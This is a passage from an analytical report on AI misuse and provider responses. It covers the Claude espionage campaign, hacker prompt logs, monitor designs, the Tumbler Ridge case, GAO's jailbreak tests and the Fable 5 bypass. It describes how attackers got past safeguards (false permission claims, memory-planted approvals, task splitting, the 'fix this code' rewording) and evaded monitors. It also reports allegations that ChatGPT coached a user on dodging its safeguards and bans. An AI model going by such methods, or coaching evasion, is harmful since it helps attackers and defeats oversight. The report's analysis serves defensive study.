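| Anthropic publishes its account | 13 November 2025 |

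Without the first date, nobody outside Anthropic can work out how long detection took. Anthropic says only that the cover story let the attackers "fly under the radar for long enough to launch their campaign". Some of Claude's work continued across sessions over several days, but part of it could have happened after Anthropic noticed the campaign.

Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so the response time varied by account. Some attackers may have lost access within hours and others only after ten days. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts there were, or whether the operators opened new ones. It also told victims "as appropriate", but doesn't say how many or how soon.

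The two months between detection and publication mattered less to victims who already knew of the attack than to other companies, which meanwhile had no description of a method that someone might have been using on them.

### Too late for some victims

Together, the two stages took about 3 to 10½ hours, from looking for a weakness to having a sorted collection of stolen data. This leaves out the time Claude spent collecting passwords and moving through the network, for which Anthropic gives no figures. If the examples are typical, the harm time for a single victim may have been less than a day.

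By the timing rule, a ten-day response was much too slow to protect an organisation the attackers had already broken into, and the defence failed for the organisations that lost data. Even an instant ban would have been too late if Anthropic had taken a day to notice them.

Anthropic's response did better against the campaign as a whole. The bans stopped the attackers from continuing through their Claude accounts, and a warned victim could look for hidden accounts on its systems and change its passwords. Some of the attacks on the other 25 or so targets probably failed because the target had good defences or because Claude invented a password, so the bans probably didn't save all of those targets. To show what the bans prevented, Anthropic would have to say how many attacks were still making progress when it closed the accounts.

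Anthropic also found evidence that the attackers had passed their access to other teams, who could keep spying without Claude. Closing the attackers' accounts would not stop those teams. In cases like this, the response is complete only when the victim has removed the intruders, and an AI provider can speed that up only by warning the victim quickly. A safety case for hacking should therefore include how long the provider takes to warn victims as well as how long it takes to ban accounts.

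The attackers gave themselves away by continuing for so long. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, faster than any human hacker could. This speed shortened the time they needed to do harm but probably also made them easier to notice. A more patient group could have worked at the pace of an ordinary programmer, stealing less each day but perhaps for many more days.

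### How far to trust the account

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see only what happened in Claude. It did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own logs. Anthropic's summary of its report at first described thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower.

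Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story. It ends its report by advising security teams to use AI for defence, and argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial to defenders. When the company published a longer report on misuse in September 2026, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking meaningful questions.

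The complaint fits the 2025 report better than the September 2026 report that prompted it. For several of its hacking cases, the 2026 report lists internet addresses and domains that outsiders can check. It also notes that Microsoft had already described one group's method, which used hotel wifi to infect guests' devices. Nothing comparable supports the 2025 account, and its 80–90% figure is hard to check. Its general outline still seems believable, because it mentions the invented passwords and the low success rate, which a report written purely to impress would probably have left out.

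### The method spreads

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every type of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted this way of working. Free software now does much of what the 2025 group had to build for itself. Several of the newer cases include times:

| Attackers | What they did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
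| Another suspected affiliate | Copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model | About 4 days |
| A French-speaking activist | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media | A month on stolen access keys |

The criminal never got access to the unreleased model. The activist broke into more targets than the state group did in 2025, though many of them were probably easier.

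The activist rotated among keys stolen from Anthropic's customers so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic, which made them harder to detect. Anthropic doesn't say how far into the month it noticed the attacks.

These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, so three hours is not a typical time for a break-in. People directed every step in several of the most serious cases, which suggests that automation makes attacks faster and cheaper but not necessarily more harmful. Anthropic found no malicious hacking through its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may have prevented it, or it may have gone unnoticed.

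Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the AI's work rather than in technical skill. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to detect this. However, it cannot learn from banned accounts what the attackers it missed have in common.

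### What attackers' own logs contain

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published a study of hackers' prompt logs, the records that tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave on users' computers. The hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found that users usually claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no elaborate jailbreaks. Some users said they owned the equipment, and others called the work a bug bounty or a "capture the flag" contest, in which people practise hacking on systems built for the purpose. One wrote the claim into the tool's permanent memory, so that every later session began with a statement that all targets were "pre-approved". Another group split its attacks among more than a dozen specialised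 agents and described the work in neutral words, much as the 2025 group had.

Refusals often came too late or had little effect. One user asked for help testing a home network against floods of traffic, and the model wrote the software. It objected only after it had built the basic tool, when the conversation suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another user met a refusal and switched to a model without safeguards, whose agent then copied a database of more than 1,300 people. The models were also inconsistent. In one set of sessions, a model refused to run an exploit against a business's website without written permission, but elsewhere it accepted the user's claim of "my own server" and helped with password attacks.

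Talos's conclusion that the safeguards gave little protection is fair for the attackers it studied, but they may not be representative. People who gave up after a refusal would leave short logs or none, and careful hackers don't leave their files in public. Some of the users also appeared to be legitimate security researchers, whom a model ought to help. Logs on an attacker's computer contain the model's answers but don't show whether the provider later flagged or banned the user.

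Newer models may refuse more. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested models on 1,849 prompts requesting help with cyber misuse. The two best closed models gave a prohibited answer less than 1% of the time, while the leading downloadable model did so 44% of the time. Stricter refusals at the best companies will push some attackers towards models that nobody monitors, as happened with the user who copied the database.

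### Asking the model what it has just done

If a false claim of permission can get a model to help, the provider needs a way to detect the misuse afterwards. Anthropic has used one called self-assessment since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

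*难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes one of Anthropic's examples. A user who claims to be running a security exercise asks for a program that encrypts a folder. The user then asks for the program to delete the originals, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. Claude writes all of it, then labels the conversation as ransomware, notes that it did not refuse, and gives the conversation the highest priority, 10.

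*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 study of monitoring systems, had already found that models often answer requests that they can identify as harmful. A model might therefore help a user and then report them, because the hidden question draws on knowledge that the model had but did not act on.

The method also takes little extra computation, because the system has already processed the conversation and Claude needs to write only a few more words. A second Phoenix article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2%. It also reports that self-assessment works poorly for blocking attacks in real time, cutting attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker can see what triggered the block and reword it. Anthropic therefore lets the conversation continue and groups the flags by customer every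 night. Accounts with several serious flags in a day go to its safety team. In September this led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

### What the 78% measures

On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier rates as high priority. The false positive rate is 1%.

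The 78% is the share of misuse caught by a stronger classifier that self-assessment also catches, not the share of all misuse. If the stronger classifier catches 60% of all misuse, self-assessment catches 78% of that, or 47% of the total. Self-assessment might also catch anywhere from none to all of the misuse that the classifier misses, so its overall catch rate could be anywhere from 47% to 87%. The two probably miss some of the same misuse, because Claude learned to write its assessments from examples produced by a stronger Claude model.

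Most flags will be false alarms, as with other monitors. If a service has 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 are harmful, self-assessment would flag about 780 harmful conversations and 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, which is why the priority scores and nightly grouping matter so much.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same model that fell for a trick also judges the conversation. A separate, weaker classifier understands less, but the attacker has not spent the conversation persuading it. The ransomware example suggests that Claude can sometimes see through a story it has just gone along with. The 2025 campaign would be a harder test because each copy of Claude saw one small job and a believable explanation, so an honest assessment of any single conversation might well have been "harmless".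 Grouping conversations by customer would help only if enough of the jobs looked suspicious and Anthropic could link the accounts.

Another gap in misuse detection has involved customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping any of their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company began a public trial of a system for these customers. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

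Nightly grouping is also slow compared with the attacks. A three-hour break-in that starts at a random time of day has a seven-in-eight chance of ending before the next grouping, and someone still has to review the flags. Self-assessment may stop a criminal's later break-ins, but it will usually be too late to stop the first unless a flag can also raise an immediate alarm.

### Catching an attack in mid-answer

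A probe, like the one in Anthropic's latest biology classifiers, is faster because it reads the model's internal activity while the model is still working. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*) built one for Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI. This recurrent probe updates a running summary with each new token, so its score also reflects earlier parts of the conversation. Running on one extra chip, it reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% when 64 people were using the model at once.

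Alfano and colleagues divided records of agents' work into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, which read the text, caught 72.7%. They set both monitors to flag at most 5% of a group of difficult but harmless sessions. The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

Part of the probe's lead comes from its specialised training on about a million labelled chunks, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model working from written instructions. The lead nearly disappeared when Alfano and colleagues tested single requests instead of long sessions. The probe caught 79% of the harmful requests, and Kimi K3 caught 75% with about half as many false alarms.

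The 93.1% is a share of chunks, not of attacks, and a good disguise might hide every harmful chunk in an attack. A language model labeled the chunks, and Alfano and colleagues excluded from the test any chunk on which its lines of reasoning led to different verdicts. The excluded chunks probably include the most ambiguous cases, such as a network scan by someone who claims to be a security tester, and the 2025 campaign consisted largely of such cases.

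They also replayed attacks that had already beaten Beam's own safeguards. With the probe running, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one recorded attack still succeeded without being flagged. The attacks had also been prepared without feedback from the probe.

A company using a probe like this has to decide what to do in the seconds after a flag. If it blocks the answer, the attacker learns which wording to avoid, but letting the answer through gives a three-hour attack more time. Pausing the whole account until someone reviews it avoids both problems, but if the attacker is using a stolen key, the pause also cuts off the customer who owns it.

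## Flagged users who plan violence: Tumbler Ridge and a US government test

The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign relied on Claude for most of the hands-on work, so closing their accounts at least stopped that work. But someone planning a shooting may not need a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned a user over possible violence, and that user carried out a mass shooting the following year.

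### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account. Human reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI closed the account. The reviewers did not refer the case to the police because they did not see "credible and imminent planning".

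Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm critical of OpenAI, adds that some of them wanted to contact the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter doesn't describe what the user wrote, so outsiders can't judge from it who was right.

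| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI flags, reviews and bans the account |
| February 2026 | The shooting takes place, and OpenAI contacts the police afterwards |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI discloses a second account and promises changes |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologises to the town |
| September 2026 | Mother Jones, a US magazine, publishes allegations about the conversations |
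| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI announces new limits and a count of its police referrals |

OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed the shooter's second account. The company found that account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary doesn't say when the shooter opened the account, how long she used it, or why the system had not linked it to the first.

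By the time of the letter, OpenAI had relaxed its rule for referrals. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and OpenAI can report a user even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary says the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She says OpenAI worked with experts on the new criteria "several months ago", which suggests the work began before the shooting. If the new rule was also in force by then, applying it to accounts OpenAI had already banned might have led to a report in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of those accounts.

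She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence.

Later allegations concern what ChatGPT told the shooter. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarises the Mother Jones article, which alleges that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article does not describe its sources. *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) adds that ChatGPT allegedly gave her tips for avoiding another ban, and reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the shooting. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes further allegations, published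 in November, that ChatGPT helped with weapon accessories. If these reports are accurate, the model's own safeguards failed as well.

### What a ban leaves untouched

Under the timing rule, OpenAI's defence succeeded against the first account, because the company detected the user and closed the account more than seven months before the attack. But the ban did nothing about the shooter's intention, and she could still open another account or carry on without a chatbot.

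A safety case built on uplift could also count this as a success. Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that would have happened without the model, so if ChatGPT gave the shooter no useful help, the shooting adds nothing to their total harm. This is a reasonable way to judge whether releasing the model made attacks more likely, but it leaves out many Canadians' complaint that OpenAI had a possible warning and did not share it.

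Reporting users to the police can reduce harm that the model did not cause. Suppose ten people a year would commit an attack with or without a chatbot. Four of them reveal enough to a chatbot for the company to report them, and the police stop two of the four. Eight attacks then happen instead of ten. If the company only banned the four, all ten attacks would still happen, unless losing the chatbot changed someone's mind.

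A ban also stops the company from monitoring the user. If the person moves to an account that the company can't link to the old one, reviewers can't see whether the threats are becoming more specific. Leaving the account open to watch it would be worse if the model kept giving useful help. So the ban is a natural time to decide about a referral, since the reviewers have just read the conversations and may not get another chance.

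### When to tell the police

OpenAI's published threshold, as Edelson quotes it, was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In June 2025 the attack was more than seven months away, so the reviewers may have been right that it was not imminent. Requiring imminence works for emergencies but excludes anyone who takes months to prepare, however credible the threat.

Dropping that requirement would catch more attackers, but also many more people who are not dangerous. The figures below are invented. They assume that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and that ten of those accounts belong to people who will later attack someone.

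| What the company reports | Accounts reported | Future attackers among them | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only explicit, imminent plans | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Credible risks, with or without a plan | 1,000 | 6 | 994 |
| Every banned account | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 |

Moving from the first rule to the second adds 225 reports for each extra attacker found, and moving from the second to the third adds 2,250. The police would have to investigate all these reports, and they might give the ten real cases less attention under the third rule than under the second. Even when a report is correct, the police may not find grounds to act.

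OpenAI has argued that reporting users to the police too often also does harm. It said in a statement to the Globe and Mail that officers arriving unannounced could cause "distress" to a young person. That is a fair point, and for someone in a mental health crisis the visit could end much worse. But the harm depends on how the police respond as well as on whether they are told. A phone call or a visit with a mental health worker might do less damage than armed officers at the door.

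A further objection is that making these reports requires a company to scan private conversations and have staff read some of them. The company may also send the police a person's fantasies, fiction or confessions. Users who know this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts. Some of them would have been harmless anyway, but others would miss a chance to be steered towards help, and the company would get no warning. A global company also has to decide what to do in countries where a police report could put the user in danger.

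Canadian officials have pushed to give companies less discretion over reporting. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for reporting, and he called Altman's apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Federal ministers described their meeting with OpenAI as "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. After the Mother Jones article, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers the federal government's reaction.

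A national threshold for reporting users would hold every provider to the same rule and take the decision away from a company with a reputation to protect. But if the law punished companies for missing an attacker and not for reporting a harmless user, a cautious legal department would probably report nearly everyone. A law could reduce that pressure by protecting companies that followed a documented review process but reached the wrong decision.

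OpenAI has published one figure on how its revised rule is working. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so this is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. Without one, nobody can tell whether the new rule has led to more reports.

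Even with a baseline, a count of referrals would be little help in judging whether the threshold is right. For that, OpenAI would need to publish how many referrals the police considered credible, how long after the first flag it made each referral, and how many of the banned users it didn't refer later came to police attention. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be an obvious place for these figures.

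In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT would give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI is also working on ending conversations in which a user fixates on violence. These measures may reduce the help that a future attacker gets, but ending a conversation, like banning a user, doesn't prevent the person from carrying out an attack.

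### Four undercover tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok respond when someone asks outright for help with an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and made public on 18 November, describes the tests. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. It tested each chatbot once and did not publish which result came from which company.

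*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and began with prompts taken from published research, which failed on all four platforms. They then adapted each request to the previous reply and got what they wanted with common techniques for bypassing safeguards. They had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours, but succeeded on each in less than 12.

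Because the prepared prompts failed, anyone who based a safety case only on tests with published prompts would have wrongly concluded that all four platforms were safe against this attacker. The improvised requests are much closer to what a persistent person would do.

All four platforms suggested a method and specific targets, and three also suggested when to attack. GAO consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited suggested locations. It judged the information good enough for someone to plan and carry out an attack, though it did not build a device or check every step. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another did not account for high walls around the target.

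Four tests are too few to compare companies, but they give some evidence about the platforms as a group. If each platform stopped half of the people who tried this hard, all four would fail only about 6% of the time, so most such attempts would probably have succeeded last spring. The result doesn't apply to biological weapons, where companies have put their strongest safeguards.

The tests are weaker evidence of uplift. GAO says the platforms turned existing information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months, but its summary describes no comparison group that tried to plan the same attacks with a search engine. The time saved could still matter a great deal, because a shorter planning stage gives relatives, shopkeepers and police fewer chances to notice.

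### What happened to the test accounts

GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts, and the companies did not know about the tests. The results are therefore a rare outside check on account enforcement, which OpenAI had switched off for its British government testers.

According to Brinsa, one company suspended the account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after their tests, and GAO could not tell whether the safeguards or an error had caused the deletions. GAO's summary mentions refusals, removed content and suspensions among the platforms' responses, but no warnings to the account holders or reports to the police.

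The suspension came too late under the timing rule, because the investigators already had the plan. But a real attacker would still have had to get the materials and travel to the target. A report to the police during that time could have prevented the attack, while a ban could not. For attacks that need only a few hours of a model's help, reporting the user may be the only response a company has left once the safeguards fail.

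These conversations should also have been easier to refer than the Tumbler Ridge account. According to O'Leary's letter, a dangerous user might not discuss target, means and timing, but in three of GAO's four tests the platform supplied all of them. However, the investigators gave false reasons for asking. A reviewer might have read the exchange as research for a novel, and would have had to decide whether a novelist needs a plan that works at a real address.

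### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. These statements may well be true, but GAO has not published repeat tests of newer models.

Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings, but accepted that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic also objected to comparing the models. The company told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. A single convincing lie may still defeat several layers if they all rely on the user's stated reason for asking.

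OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That failure rate of under 1% is compatible with GAO's result, because an attacker needs only a few useful answers and can ignore the refusals. The plan may also have come partly from answers that OpenAI counted as acceptable. In that case, grading each answer separately would miss the problem, as it does when an attacker splits a forbidden question into harmless pieces.

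FedScoop describes a similar exchange with a company it doesn't name. The company's representatives told GAO that about a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," said Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work.

SpaceXAI replied that GAO's results came from paid American accounts, for which it has separate moderation policies. Brinsa, citing FedScoop, says the company considers such accounts lower risk than free or foreign ones. A paying customer is easier to trace, which helps if the company later has to identify the person to the police. But traceability is a weak reason to relax the filters, since GAO's investigators got the same status by buying a subscription.

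Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027 and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks.

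## The release, withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that people would probably find jailbreaks. This was consistent with its answer to GAO that any one of its safeguards can fail. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because of one reported bypass, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone.

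### What Anthropic argued at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system notifies the user.

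In the launch post, Anthropic accepted that nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks. Its goal was to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone used them at scale. This is close to Schwartau's rule but less strict, because it covers only use "at scale". If a criminal used a jailbreak a few times before the company noticed, that would not count as a failure. This standard is reasonable for most hacking, but harder to accept if a single break-in could shut down a power grid.

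Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days to make this detection possible, but most of the evidence it offered was about preventing jailbreaks. An outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another tester sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful ones, even when the tester applied one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The institute had broken every system it had examined by the end of 2025, so Anthropic had good reason to expect it to succeed again. The launch post gives no figure for how quickly the company would notice a jailbreak in use.

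### A margin of blocked requests

Attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions about software flaws, so a cybersecurity classifier has to draw its line through the middle of ordinary professional work. In July Anthropic published the four classes its classifiers try to distinguish:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
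| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

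Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the bottom two rows the *safety margin*. Most are probably harmless, but Anthropic has the classifiers block them so that a small bypass yields little of value.

Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100, and the dangerous ones score above 70. If the classifier blocks only those, a disguise that lowers the score by 20 points lets through a dangerous request that would have scored 85. If it blocks everything above 40, the disguised request scores 65 and is still blocked. The disguise then helps only with requests that would have scored between 40 and 60, none of which is dangerous. An attacker would need a disguise that lowers the score by more than 30 points to get any dangerous request through.

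The margin gives less protection against a disguise that changes the whole appearance of a request, because such a disguise may lower the score by any amount. A universal jailbreak disguises a wide range of requests in this way.

The safety margin burdens honest users, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but security professionals triggered them far more often. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that the model refused even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another researcher found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although Anthropic says it does not intend to block the class of tasks that includes secure coding.

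### "Fix this code"

The first public claim of a jailbreak came soon after the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Pliny had talked the model out of its refusals but had not got past the separate classifiers. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to get dangerous help.

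The denial depends partly on what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny apparently got past one safeguard, the model's refusal training. Anthropic counts only bypasses that give meaningful help with serious harm. This is the right test for a safety case, but it leaves the company to judge afterwards which bypasses qualify.

The second finding came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic shared their report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. According to her account in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers took open-source programs with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to "review the code for security issues". It refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then took several more steps by hand to turn the results into scripts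 for testing whether the repairs worked.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

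| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
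| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The time of the shutdown comes from *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026). Willison had a script that greeted the model about once a minute until it failed.

The order required government approval before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. It did not tell Anthropic to withdraw the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

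### The government's complaint

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order without giving technical details, and the government's case has come out mostly through unnamed officials. One told Axios that Anthropic "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," and that it knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026).

Officials also objected to Anthropic's response to the finding. They spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Anthropic says it had explicit government approval for the release.

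One official responded to the argument that other models could do the same by saying that those models were not national security threats because none had passed the level Mythos set. Because this claim is about the model, it would justify a stricter standard for Fable 5 even if the bypass was trivial. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials even insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present.

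Officials also had reasons for distrust unrelated to Amazon's report. They had recently learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The order is therefore weak evidence of how serious the government's own experts thought the bypass was.

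Many security experts sided with Anthropic. An open letter led by the security executive Alex Stamos, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, said the order "has taken the best models away from defenders" without any risk to justify it. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers Congress had not designed for models used over the internet.

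### Whether a predicted bypass refutes the argument

Anthropic said on the night of the order that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model. That seems right, within limits. If a safety case already assumes that some bypasses will be found, finding one is not enough to make it fail.

But predicting that safeguards will fail does not make the failure acceptable or show that the model is safe to deploy. The more specific predictions in Anthropic's argument can be tested. Bypasses that take little effort to find should be narrow, finding a broad one should take a lot of effort, and the company should notice and stop any that work.

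Amazon's bypass took little effort, so the safety argument holds only if the bypass was narrow. It was narrow in the tasks it unlocked, since it got Fable 5 to find and repair flaws but not, for example, to write ransomware. But it was fairly broad in the code it could be used on, because a user can ask for repairs to any code.

Amazon's report did not show whether Anthropic's monitoring could detect this kind of use, because Amazon told Anthropic what it had done. An attacker would not report their own activity, and a request to fix some code looks like millions of others. If the monitoring could not distinguish Amazon's sessions from ordinary programming, the safety argument would have to rest on the answers being harmless. Anthropic kept the data needed to check whether it could, but its public account of the episode does not mention whether the monitoring had flagged Amazon's researchers.

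The government's complaint about Anthropic's response is better founded than its complaint about the release. A company that asks to be trusted because it will repair weaknesses quickly has to take reports of them seriously. If Anthropic's first answer really was that it would do nothing, officials had some reason to doubt that it would make those repairs. But repairing every harmless bypass would block more and more legitimate work, so doing nothing is sometimes correct.

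Anthropic did not state in its launch post what sort of bypass would make it withdraw the model. Doing so could have avoided much of this argument. Without such a statement, the company can describe any bypass as one it expected, and outsiders have no agreed criterion for saying that the safety case has failed.

### Whether weaker models could do the same work

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It repeated the work in Amazon's report using other models and found that many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic lists could do that too, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

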